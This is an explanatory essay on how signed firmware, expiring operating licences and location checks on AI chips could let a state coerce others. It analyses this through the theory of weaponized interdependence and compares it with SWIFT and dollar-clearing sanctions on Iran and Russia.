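# Control of AI chip updates as a tool of coercion between states

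## Chips whose rules can be changed after sale

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Data centres wire thousands of them together, and a few firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the advanced ones. Buyers normally expect to own their chips outright and run whatever software they like. Researchers have recently proposed chips that would check each computation against a set of machine-readable conditions, called a ruleset, and accept new rulesets long after the sale. Update authority is the power to issue new rulesets in a form the chip will accept. Someone with this authority in one country could restrict or stop computing on chips in another without touching the machines. Whether states could use this to coerce each other, as they already use payment networks, depends first on what the power consists of,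 which the usual phrase "kill switch" describes poorly.

The most complete design on paper is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for the British research funder ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It puts a second, smaller computer, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor can read the chip's inputs and outputs and block the chip from running. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks in, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside, and in a harsher version it also blows microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

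The purpose was closer to arms control than to trade policy. Rival states that would never admit each other's inspectors might trust an open-source device to confirm, for example, that nobody has trained a model above an agreed size. A FlexHEG device can be limited to producing proofs about past work, and Petrie and colleagues argue that in this form it gives states no new coercive power. Coercion becomes possible when the device also enforces a ruleset that somebody else can change.

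### From a signature to a locked chip

Control over a chip's updates relies on the same cryptography that protects updates on phones and laptops. The signer holds a private key, a secret number, and the manufacturer stores a matching public key in the chip. To release new firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), the signer first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The signer then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The chip computes the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature against it. Someone without the private key can write firmware but cannot make a signature that passes this check.

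With two further checks, the signature test restricts the chip's owner as well as hackers. Secure Boot runs the test when the device starts, and halts the start-up if the test fails. Rollback protection stops the owner from returning to an older version. Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so an owner who disliked version 8 could otherwise reinstall version 7. A chip with rollback protection stores a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number.

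Both checks can be broken. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes voltage glitching as the most common physical attack on Secure Boot. The attacker disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the chip accepts an unsigned file. Designers know defences against this, but an owner with a state's laboratories and unlimited time is much harder to stop than a hacker on the network, which is why FlexHEG needs the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how well even the best enclosures on the market, made for cryptographic equipment, would withstand such an owner.

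So far, nothing requires operators to install updates. An operator satisfied with version 7 can keep running it for years. This is harmless if the device is only used to prove what work was done in the past, because its proofs show which version it runs. Enforcing a new rule on an unwilling owner requires a clock as well as a signature.

One kind of clock is the update lifetime, the period after which installed firmware expires. In the FlexHEG reports' example, the period is three months, and the guarantee processor blocks the chip if it has not installed an update in that time. A later update can shorten or lengthen the period.

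The other form is the operating licence, a signed permission with an expiry date that a particular chip needs to run. Each licence can require a minimum firmware version, so licences can be used to enforce updates. Suppose a chip runs version 7 and receives a 90-day licence on 1 January. On 1 February the key holder publishes version 8, which blocks some kind of training run. The operator can ignore the update until the licence expires on 1 April. The next licence requires at least version 8, so the operator must then install the update or lose the use of the chip.

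The chip needs a way to measure time that its owner cannot tamper with, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure real-time clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles. With a counter, however, an operator could leave chips idle and save up permitted running time for later. Short licences let new rules take effect quickly, but operators must keep fetching new ones, which is very inconvenient for a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. For such sites, they suggest data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, so that licences can come in without any data leaking out.

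The designer can have the chip fall back on expiry to a baseline ruleset instead of shutting down. This baseline is a fixed minimum of permitted computing, such as work on clusters too small to be dangerous or the running of approved models. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights for owners. But if no signer can withdraw the baseline, no signer can reliably repair it either, so any security hole in it may stay open for the life of the chip. It is also not obvious how much the baseline should permit. If it permits a lot, the rules above it hardly matter, and if it permits very little, the owner is almost as exposed as before.

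### Four powers behind one phrase

The term "kill switch" may refer to any of four powers, which differ in what they require from the network and from the owner.

| Power | What does the work | Does it need a live connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing where a chip is | Timed signals between the chip and a computer at a known place | Yes, unless an inspector visits |
| Refusing to renew a chip's permission | The old licence runs out | No |
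| Imposing a new rule on all chips | A signed update, and an expiry date that rules out staying on the old version | No; the file can travel by any channel |
| Disabling one owner's chips | Withheld licences for those chips, or a location check that ignores them | No for licences, yes for location checks |

A trusted landmark computer can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply returns within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Signals on real networks travel more slowly and take indirect routes, and Petrie and colleagues expect the method to identify little more than the country the chip is in unless the landmark is very near. The chip can also do the measuring itself and report only that it is inside a permitted area.

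Refusing to renew a chip's licence is the power closest to a "kill switch". The chip stops working if no renewal arrives. The owner controls every cable that leads to the chip and can therefore block a command to stop, but cutting the internet connection does not prevent the licence from expiring. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch.

Refusing to renew licences is also slow. If licences last 90 days and expire on evenly spread dates, a refusal that began today would stop about a third of a country's chips within 30 days and all of them within 90. To move faster, a key holder could first issue an update that shortened the licence period to a week, but the target could ignore the update until its current licences expired, and the update would clearly warn it that a refusal might follow.

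A new rule for all chips is in one respect the mildest of the four, although it sounds like the most serious. It also binds the chips of the signer and its allies, if they run the same firmware. Petrie and colleagues note that a common ruleset therefore gives its author no easy way to punish one party in particular. This protection is limited, however, because a rule that is identical on every chip can still contain a condition about location, so that the same code permits training in one country and forbids it in another.

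The key holder can single out one owner if each chip needs its own licence and a register records who owns each chip and where it is. David Dalrymple, who originated FlexHEG, had hoped to avoid a register, but he and his co-authors now think that early versions would need physical inspections, which would require one. Location checks offer another way to target chips. If a chip enters a restricted mode whenever it cannot confirm its position, whoever runs the landmark computers can trigger that mode by not answering the chip's signals. Anonymous signals would make this harder, though the operator could refuse to answer those too.

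None of the four destroys hardware. FlexHEG's designers kept the circuit that wipes keys and blows fuses fully separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A chip that has stopped because it lacks a licence will start again when it receives a valid one. This matters a good deal for coercion because the key holder can carry out the threat and later reverse it.

### Who holds the keys

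The hardware does not determine who signs updates. Petrie and colleagues allow for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

If the owner holds the only key, no one else can change the chip's rules. The owner can still commit its chips to a ruleset for a fixed term, during which even the owner cannot remove the rules, and let others verify the commitment. In consumer electronics, the vendor commonly holds the key. An update that a vendor signs under government order works exactly like one it signs by choice. Whether a government can compel the vendor to sign depends on the law of the country where the vendor has its headquarters, and a foreign customer cannot determine this by inspecting the hardware. A state may also hold the key directly, through a regulator, which at least makes clear who is responsible. Or several states may each hold a key, with a set number of signatures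 needed before a chip accepts a change.

The arrangement at the time of sale may not last, because in the FlexHEG scheme an update can rewrite the conditions for accepting later updates, including the list of signers. In Dalrymple's original concept, each ruleset would restrict what future rulesets could do, but he and his co-authors judge this most likely infeasible in early devices. Secret updates are also hard to rule out. A key holder can easily prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it never signed, for example, a secret exemption for its own laboratories would probably take hardware evidence from every device that contains the key.

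### What exists in December 2026

Manufacturers already sign firmware for many devices, and on a chip with Secure Boot nobody else can change the firmware without breaking the protection. This gives the vendor limited authority over updates. It decides what firmware the chip will accept, but it cannot make an owner install the next version. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware change might be enough to make existing accelerators require periodic authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. If so, whether today's chips come to need operating licences depends partly on what vendors choose to put in an update, and on whether customers who want the bug fixes would notice or refuse the rest. Such licences would rely on the weaker physical protection that existing chips have.

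FlexHEG itself is further off. Petrie and Aarne wanted it deployed by 2027, in time for the large data centres now being built, but their estimates suggest that building it into the chips could take longer. Manufacturers would need one to four years to alter their leading designs, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use in frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts in earnest. Add-on hardware could be ready sooner but would be less secure.

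The measures that vendors and legislators are putting in place concern the first power, seeing where chips are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI computing, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) and uses server telemetry and signal delays to check whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the tool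 is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

Congress is close to requiring something similar by law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. It would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options from which Commerce would choose: facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee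 approved in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year. The tracking site Legis1 lists 180 days, perhaps because it relies on the original bill, which had shorter deadlines. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, and that an operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

The House committee approved the bill 42–0 despite industry opposition. In July 2026, senators expected to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing promptly denounced the package (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the fiscal 2027 defence bill had two versions, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared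 in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

The last hold-out was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December he signalled his support for the chip measures, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill, though the text was still to come. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

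The feasibility of location tracking was in dispute for most of this time. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Supporters at the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied that chips already report data on temperature and power use, and that a location check would need little more. They also argued that the industry's demand was circular, because it wanted the checks validated at global scale before they were deployed at global scale.

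In November Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America records no comment from the company. Less than three weeks later Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement. The requirement makes it hard to argue that location checks cannot work at all, and accuracy to within twenty miles is usually enough to tell one country from another.

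The remaining objection is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function gives attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. The seriousness of this risk depends on which option Commerce picks, since physical inspections add no code to the chip.

Checking a chip's location does not by itself give a government authority over the chip's updates. A government that learns that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China can prosecute the smuggler or stop further sales to the customer, but the chip keeps working. The March text calls for "reliable verification" of illegal diversion, and none of the three options makes a chip need anyone's permission to run. A vendor could later add that requirement by signing firmware that locks any chip that fails its location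 check, but the new rule would take effect only if the owner accepted the update or an expiry date forced it.

Foster may want to take that further step. In May 2025 Reuters reported that he planned a bill to keep advanced chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Depending on how it is drafted, the bill could make an operating licence a legal requirement, with the US government deciding who gets one. It is unconfirmed whether he still intends to introduce it, and in what form.

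## Weaponized interdependence and whether chip updates fit the theory

If only Washington could license AI chips to operate, it would have a power much like the one it already has over international payments. In 2025, when the Chip Security Act was new, Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* applied the term "weaponized interdependence" to the tracking and remote disabling of AI chips. The political scientists Farrell and Newman had set out the idea in *International Security* in 2019, to describe a state using its authority over central points in a global network to coerce those who depend on the network. Commentators now apply the term to almost any economic pressure between governments, including many cases that involve no network. Whether chip updates fit the theory matters because the theory has implications for how long such a power lasts and whether a target can switch to an alternative.

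### From unequal networks to coercion

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman start by observing that large economic networks grow very unequal, so that a few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. In a simple model of how this can happen, each newcomer picks a partner with a probability proportional to the ties that partner already has. A bank with 30 ties is then three times as likely to attract the newcomer as a bank with 10, and each new tie makes the next one more likely. Hubs also benefit because a messaging service is more useful to each user when more people use it, and because firms at the centre of a network learn things from the traffic that others want to know.

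Once hubs exist, they are hard to avoid. Someone who leaves Facebook for a better service gains little unless their friends leave too. Banks have the same difficulty with SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative whose messages they use to arrange payments abroad. Farrell and Newman claim only that such structures resist change in the short to medium term. They also stress that businesses built the hubs to save money, not as tools of coercion.

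A government can exploit a hub if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it, such as an agency with the legal power to give the hub orders. Hubs cluster in rich industrial economies, so only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China qualify. If the hubs are in several jurisdictions, the governments have to cooperate to exploit them.

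A government with authority over a network's hubs gains two powers. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through the hubs. (Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon was a building in which a few people could watch all the others.) The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access to the network. Farrell and Newman distinguish both from the older advantages of having a large market or being a buyer's only supplier. A country shut out of the American market can still trade with everyone else. But a bank shut out of SWIFT loses its usual channel to banks everywhere, including those in countries that have no quarrel with it.

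### What the two case studies tested

Farrell and Newman chose financial messaging and the internet as cases because liberal scholars, who expect economic ties to spread power and restrain conflict, often treated finance and the internet as prime examples of decentralised networks. Evidence that power had become concentrated even there would cast serious doubt on the liberal view. The cases also differ in which of the theory's conditions hold, so the theory implies different results for each.

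The United States and the European Union both had jurisdiction over SWIFT, and the US Treasury had the agencies and legal powers to use it. Farrell and Newman therefore expected both effects as long as the US and EU agreed, and they found both. The United States monitored payment data after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under joint US and EU pressure.

About 300 cables carry 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents, and by one estimate 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passes through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. American law allowed the government to compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners, but gave it no comparable power to make them cut other countries off. For the internet, the theory therefore implied surveillance without blocking. The National Security Agency programmes that its former contractor Edward Snowden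 exposed in 2013 fit that prediction well.

The absence of blocking is weaker evidence, because Farrell and Newman give two reasons for it. Washington lacked the institutions, and it believed an open internet served American interests. Either reason could explain the restraint, so the case cannot show that the missing institutions made the difference. WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked documents, is a partial counterexample. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, recounts Natasha Tusikov's study of the case. Under American pressure, payment firms stopped processing WikiLeaks' donations, it lost its web domain, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. The government had no formal authority to block the site but achieved something close to that by pressuring companies, and a chip vendor could receive the same kind of request.

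### What critics dispute

Most of the objections appear in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2021 volume that Farrell and Newman edited with fellow political scientist Daniel Drezner. One is that targets adapt. Farrell and Newman had conceded this in 2019: states that feel exposed may withdraw from a network, build another, or look for hubs of their own to use in return. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. In their account, states stay locked into a network only while the benefits of staying outweigh the drawbacks. Drezner adds in the 2021 volume that many attempts at such coercion fail because the targets anticipated them.

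Hubs also differ in how easily others can replace them. Farrell and Newman note that oil has so many sellers that no single point controls the market. Drezner says Russia has had uneven results at best from using its gas pipelines as leverage. He expects leverage to last longer where a rival would need huge fixed investments to replace the hub, and to be fragile where a new invention could displace it. By that standard, AI chips are a mixed case, since factories are very expensive to build but chip designs change quickly.

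Farrell and Newman narrowed their term in response to looser uses of it. In their closing chapter, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, they distinguish traditional sanctions, which deny access to a country's own market, from newer ones that deny access to the networks that underlie the world economy. The narrower definition makes the theory easier to defend, but anyone who applies it to chips has to show that there is a network.

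Firms may also resist. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused for most of the decade, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone company. It complied after the attacks of September 2001, when the Treasury concluded that it could enforce subpoenas. This supports the condition about domestic institutions, because the hub and the jurisdiction were in place for years before the government could use them.

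The objection most relevant to policy is that overuse destroys the tool. "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse," writes the historian Harold James in the 2021 volume. Stuster is not convinced. He thinks rivals would build alternatives to any dominant power, whether or not it abused its position, and that the research so far cannot separate the effects of dominance from those of abuse. He also points out that American coercion had not yet done much to weaken the United States' central position in these networks. Farrell and Newman worry more about allies than about rivals, because West European governments are the most likely to control important hubs or to be able to build their own.

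By 2025 Farrell and Newman were more concerned about imitation. *The Weaponized World Economy*, their Foreign Affairs cover story that year, dates the real start of the age of weaponized interdependence to June 2025, when Washington announced a "framework deal" with China. China had restricted exports of rare-earth metals that spring, and they argue that the United States was now learning what it was like to be the target of its own methods. Drezner had cited China's 2010 cut-off of the same metals to Japan as an example of coercion that weakened the coercer in the long run. Fifteen years later China still had enough leverage to matter, so the erosion that James fears can evidently be slow.

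Bruce Jentleson, another contributor to the volume, objects that Farrell and Newman measure power and give too little attention to influence, meaning whether targets do what the coercer wants. Drezner largely agrees. When he wrote, American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign parties for dealing with the target, had worked on European allies. A state that controls a hub needs fewer partners, loses less by trying coercion and has less reason to fear that another rich state will rescue the target. These advantages make coercion more tempting, but Drezner sees little sign that they make the target more likely to yield. So even if chip updates fit the theory perfectly, a threat to use them might still fail.

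### Is there a network?

Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI chip design at between 70 and 95 per cent in 2025. The exact figure matters less to a government than it would to a competition authority, because the other main makers Kellerman names, AMD and Google, are American too. A buyer who leaves Nvidia for either remains within reach of US law. Buyers can escape that reach by switching to Chinese chips, which Kellerman considers the weak point of the whole idea, since any American leverage would fade if Chinese designers caught up.

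A large market share does not amount to a network. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared infrastructure. AI chips have few suppliers, but a chip that runs for years without outside help is otherwise an ordinary good. A country that relies on importing such chips has the older problem of depending on a particular supplier.

With an expiry date, every chip needs a new signature each quarter, so thousands of data centres come to depend on a continuing flow of them from a single node. This network is about as unequal as a network can be, because the key holder has a tie to every chip and no chip can get its renewal from another.

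An important difference from SWIFT is that Nvidia does not connect its customers to each other. Stuster notes that the theory of weaponized interdependence is about "betweenness", a node's position as a broker between others that have no direct connection. Banks reach each other through SWIFT, but a data centre in Brazil does not need Nvidia to reach one in Japan, and the licences it receives would be just as useful if it were the only customer.

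Lock-in is stronger than SWIFT's for chips already in use, but weaker when a country buys its next chips. A bank cut off from SWIFT can fall back on slower channels, but a chip that accepts only one signer's key cannot take updates from anyone else unless its owner breaks the protection. At the next purchase, the buyer can choose another make without first persuading everyone else to switch, though engineers will have to adapt software they wrote for the old chips. Drezner makes a similar distinction in general terms: two-way dependence offers more ways out than dependence on a whole network. If frontier users retire their chips after about three or four years, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, a key holder's leverage over a country would fade over roughly that period unless the country kept buying such chips.

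Another mismatch with the theory is how the hub comes about. Drezner suggests that weaponized interdependence tends to emerge where nobody has noticed the possibility and where private firms rather than governments run the network. Both conditions make future targets less wary. In energy and transport, where states are visibly in charge, customers have been warier and coercion has seldom worked. Buyers of a FlexHEG device containing a government's key would know its purpose from the start. Ordinary vendor firmware looks much more like SWIFT in its early years, because customers accept it for the bug fixes.

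### Jurisdiction and legal powers

SWIFT had its headquarters in Belgium, but it kept a copy of its records in Virginia, so it had difficulty resisting the US Treasury. The physical location of a signing key probably matters less. An American vendor could store its key in Switzerland, and American courts would still have power over the company and the executives who decide when to use the key.

The country where the chips are assembled may also have some influence, though only briefly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a scheme in which the assembler loads each device with the public keys of the states whose signatures are needed to change the rules. A government with authority over the assembly plant could influence whose keys are loaded. After the chip ships, that government has no special power over it unless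 one of the keys is its own.

A government could give a vendor three kinds of order, and the easiest to give is an order not to sign an update. American export controls cover software as well as hardware, so the Commerce Department can require a company to get permission before sending an update to a particular foreign customer. In a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block many dealings with foreign parties.

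An order to disclose information also has clear precedents, including the subpoenas to SWIFT. The Chip Security Act would add another, since the text Kellerman quotes would let the Secretary of Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require exporters to supply the details. Kellerman thinks the government could easily subpoena the location data that vendors collect even without such a record.

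The US government may lack the legal power to make a vendor sign new software. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, the FBI found another way in, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled. Kellerman thinks the US government could plausibly direct firms to disable chips in wartime. In peacetime, a vendor with foreign customers would have good commercial reasons to contest such an order, and it might win.

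Operating licences would make this legal uncertainty much less important. Suppose the US government wants to stop a data centre abroad. If the chips run indefinitely, it has to make the vendor sign a harmful update and then get the owner to install it. If the chips need a licence renewal every 90 days, it only has to forbid the vendor to sign the renewal, and export-control law already handles such prohibitions well. If it forbade the vendor to sign updates for chips without an expiry date, the owner would lose bug fixes and new features, but the machines would keep running.

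### What a chip would report

SWIFT's hub accumulated records because messages passed through it. But AI chips run on their owner's premises, and the vendor learns only what the chip or its software sends out. The data sent by Nvidia's fleet tool includes a machine's rough location.

A FlexHEG device could report far more. Petrie and colleagues describe signed records, called receipts, of each piece of work the chip has done. With enough receipts, an owner could prove that the recorded work used the full capacity of its data centre, leaving none for a secret training run. Receipts might also show whether a model's training included a particular technique, and the device's logs could show which other chips had received the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

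The designers intend owners to release only narrow conclusions and keep the details private. Aarne and Petrie point out that the user always knows what a device is verifying and can refuse to provide the proof. This protects the user if the device only verifies. But if someone else writes the ruleset, they could make the chip stop working unless the user sends a report. Aarne and Petrie give a demand that chips "phone home" as an example of an abusive future rule.

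With chips, surveillance would largely depend on the power to block. On the internet, by contrast, Washington could watch but had little formal power to cut anyone off. In the extreme case of a data centre whose data link only lets data in, the owner would be fully exposed to the chokepoint effect but barely exposed to the panopticon effect, although the licence register would still list its chips.

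### How this differs from export bans and market power

An export ban stops only future purchases. Chips already in the country remain useful until they fail or become obsolete, so a buyer who expects a ban can stockpile. A stockpile gives no protection under update authority, because every chip still needs the next signature. A refusal to renew would stop the whole stock within one licence period, while a ban might take years to have a comparable effect.

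The difference is especially clear for smuggled chips. Kellerman cites a median estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, which supplied some 6 per cent of the country's capacity for running AI models and 10 per cent of its capacity for training them. Higher estimates reach 30 and 40 per cent. The ban had no further effect on those chips once they crossed the border, but a key holder that knew or suspected which chips had been smuggled could have let their licences lapse.

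Some export bans are weaponized interdependence. In August 2020 the United States barred foreign factories from supplying the Chinese company Huawei with chips made using American software or technology. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea risked losing American software and equipment if they disobeyed, and Huawei's supplies suffered badly. The United States used its control of a central part of the supply chain to govern firms in third countries, which is the kind of coercion Farrell and Newman describe. Update authority extends such a ban to hardware that the customer has already paid for.

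Update authority also differs from a vendor's ordinary market power. A vendor with market power can charge more or refuse to sell, but its customers can look elsewhere the next time they buy. Update authority comes from sales already made, and it depends on whether the chips need the vendor's renewals rather than on the vendor's market share. Even a vendor with a tenth of the market could stop every chip it had sold if all of them needed its renewals.

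A rough measure of a country's exposure is the share of its AI computing that runs on chips from vendors under the coercer's jurisdiction, multiplied by the share of those chips that need their operating licences renewed. If American vendors had supplied 80 per cent of a country's computing and a quarter of that needed renewal, Washington could put 20 per cent of the total at risk. As of December 2026, ordinary AI chips run without operating licences, so exposure by this measure is close to zero, however dominant Nvidia is.

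### Three cases at the edge of the definition

Farrell and Newman's definition of weaponized interdependence concerns states, so it excludes a vendor that lets a foreign customer's licences lapse in a dispute over money with no government involved. Drezner's broader definition could include that vendor, because it covers any actor that exploits its position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage. The narrower definition better suits a question about coercion between states, but it is hard to apply when outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company or its government made the decision. In 2018 SWIFT removed Iranian banks under the threat of American sanctions while maintaining in public that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A vendor that expects trouble from its government might similarly cut off a customer and cite a breach of contract.

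The chokepoint effect mostly does not apply to a chip that never needs renewal, because its owner can decline any update that tightens the rules. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, since the rules can then only become more permissive. Its drawback is that nobody can make owners fix security flaws. A ratchet also protects owners only if the original rules were generous. Aarne and Petrie imagine chips that ship under very strict rules after some AI disaster, with permissions added over time. A state that controlled those permissions could grant them to friends and withhold them from others, perhaps by making them depend on a chip's location, even if the chips never expired. The panopticon effect is also possible without renewal if the chip reports its location from the day of sale.

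If the current rules last indefinitely, a state that can veto changes but not make them can keep the rules as they are and bargain over any amendment, but it cannot take away computing that anyone already has. If the rules expire and every approver must sign each renewal, that state can lock all the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose letting a smaller number of approvers renew the current rules.

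Even then, this is an odd chokepoint, because the state that refuses to sign also loses the use of its own chips. Farrell and Newman's theory is about lopsided dependence, so it hardly fits a veto that hurts its user as much as anyone else. Aarne and Petrie describe how the dependence could become lopsided if an approver secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips and then refused to sign for anyone else's.

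## SWIFT disconnections and dollar-clearing sanctions

Governments used payment networks against each other well before anyone proposed doing the same with chips, so there is a record to learn from. News reports often call all of these episodes "SWIFT sanctions", which confuses two mechanisms. SWIFT carries messages between banks and is governed by European law. Dollar clearing settles dollar payments through banks under US jurisdiction, which the US government can punish without other states' agreement. Control over chip updates could resemble either, depending on whether several states have to agree or one can decide alone.

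### Messages in Belgium, money in New York

Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Korean manufacturer $10 million. The importer's bank sends payment instructions over SWIFT, which doesn't move the money itself. The transfer takes place in New York, where each bank keeps an account with a larger bank, called its correspondent. The Turkish bank's correspondent deducts $10 million from the Turkish bank's account, and the Korean bank's correspondent adds $10 million to the Korean bank's account. The correspondents then settle with each other through CHIPS, a private clearing system, or through the Federal Reserve. Because the payment passes through the United States, American sanctions law applies to it, even though neither trader is American.

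A bank that loses access to SWIFT keeps its dollars and its New York account. It can still send instructions by telex or email if its correspondent will act on them, though this is slower and more open to fraud. If it loses its correspondent, it has to find another bank willing to make its dollar payments, even if it still has access to SWIFT.

SWIFT's account of sanctions describes it as a cooperative under Belgian law, whose roughly 2,400 shareholders elect a board of 25 directors from banks around the world. The central banks of the G-10 group of rich countries oversee it, led by Belgium's. SWIFT says that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and that, as a Belgian company, it must comply with EU regulations and cannot choose among different countries' sanctions. On paper, removing a bank therefore requires an EU decision, which all 27 member governments must agree to. The US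 Treasury can stop a bank's dollar payments just by putting the bank on a list, since every bank in New York must then refuse its business.

### Iran from 2012 to 2018

Iran was the first country whose banks SWIFT disconnected, and this followed months of American pressure. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a private campaign led by prominent US policymakers, wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using the system to finance its nuclear programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT itself. Farrell and Newman think the EU probably would not have acted without this pressure, although it had its own worries about Iran.

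The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012), dated 15 March, added one paragraph to an existing decision that prohibited the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian institutions on the EU's sanctions list. The same day, SWIFT (2012) announced that it would disconnect those institutions on 17 March at 16.00 GMT. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) puts the number of banks at some 30, while Ruggi's 2024 essay on how states respond to economic coercion gives 15.

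Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. It is very hard to say how much of this drop the SWIFT disconnection caused, because an EU oil embargo and American sanctions on Iran's central bank took effect the same year.

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Farrell and Newman call the SWIFT ban a key bargaining point in the talks, and Ruggi classes the deal as submission, in which a target concedes to get its access back. That seems fair, but the financial pressure was probably one cause among several. Iran kept installing centrifuges for more than a year after the disconnection, and the talks moved quickly only after Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013.

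SWIFT reconnected many of the Iranian banks in January 2016, after the EU took them off its list. The relief disappointed Tehran because Washington kept its own ban on clearing dollars for Iran and the large European banks stayed away. In May 2016 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met some of these European banks in London to assure them that legitimate business with Iran was permissible. HSBC's chief legal officer replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing any.

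In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal. The EU wanted to keep the deal, and no EU regulation required SWIFT to act against Iranian banks, but in November SWIFT suspended some of them under the threat of American sanctions, a step it calls "regrettable". Farrell and Newman think Washington might have struggled to use SWIFT in 2012 against concerted European opposition, but the 2018 suspension counts against that view. SWIFT's directors come from large international banks that need dollar clearing, which the United States alone controls. The United States could therefore use its control over clearing to force a decision on messaging that formally required European cooperation.

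This time the pressure produced no nuclear concession. Washington's demands had grown to twelve, covering missiles and Iran's allies across the Middle East as well as the nuclear programme. Iran responded by enriching uranium well beyond the limits of the deal, and Ruggi notes that it also gradually rebuilt its oil exports through smuggling. Similar sanctions on Iran had contributed to an agreement when Europe and America acted together on a limited demand, but they failed when America acted alone and asked for much more. The Iranians had also learned that a concession might not bring lasting relief.

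### Russia from 2022

Western governments limited seven Russian banks' access to SWIFT after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to Kikuchi and Liu's *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (2023), the banks could no longer deal with Western counterparts in dollars or euros, and some turned to a Chinese system. The EU left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank because European companies paid for Russian oil and gas through them. It added Sberbank to the list in June.

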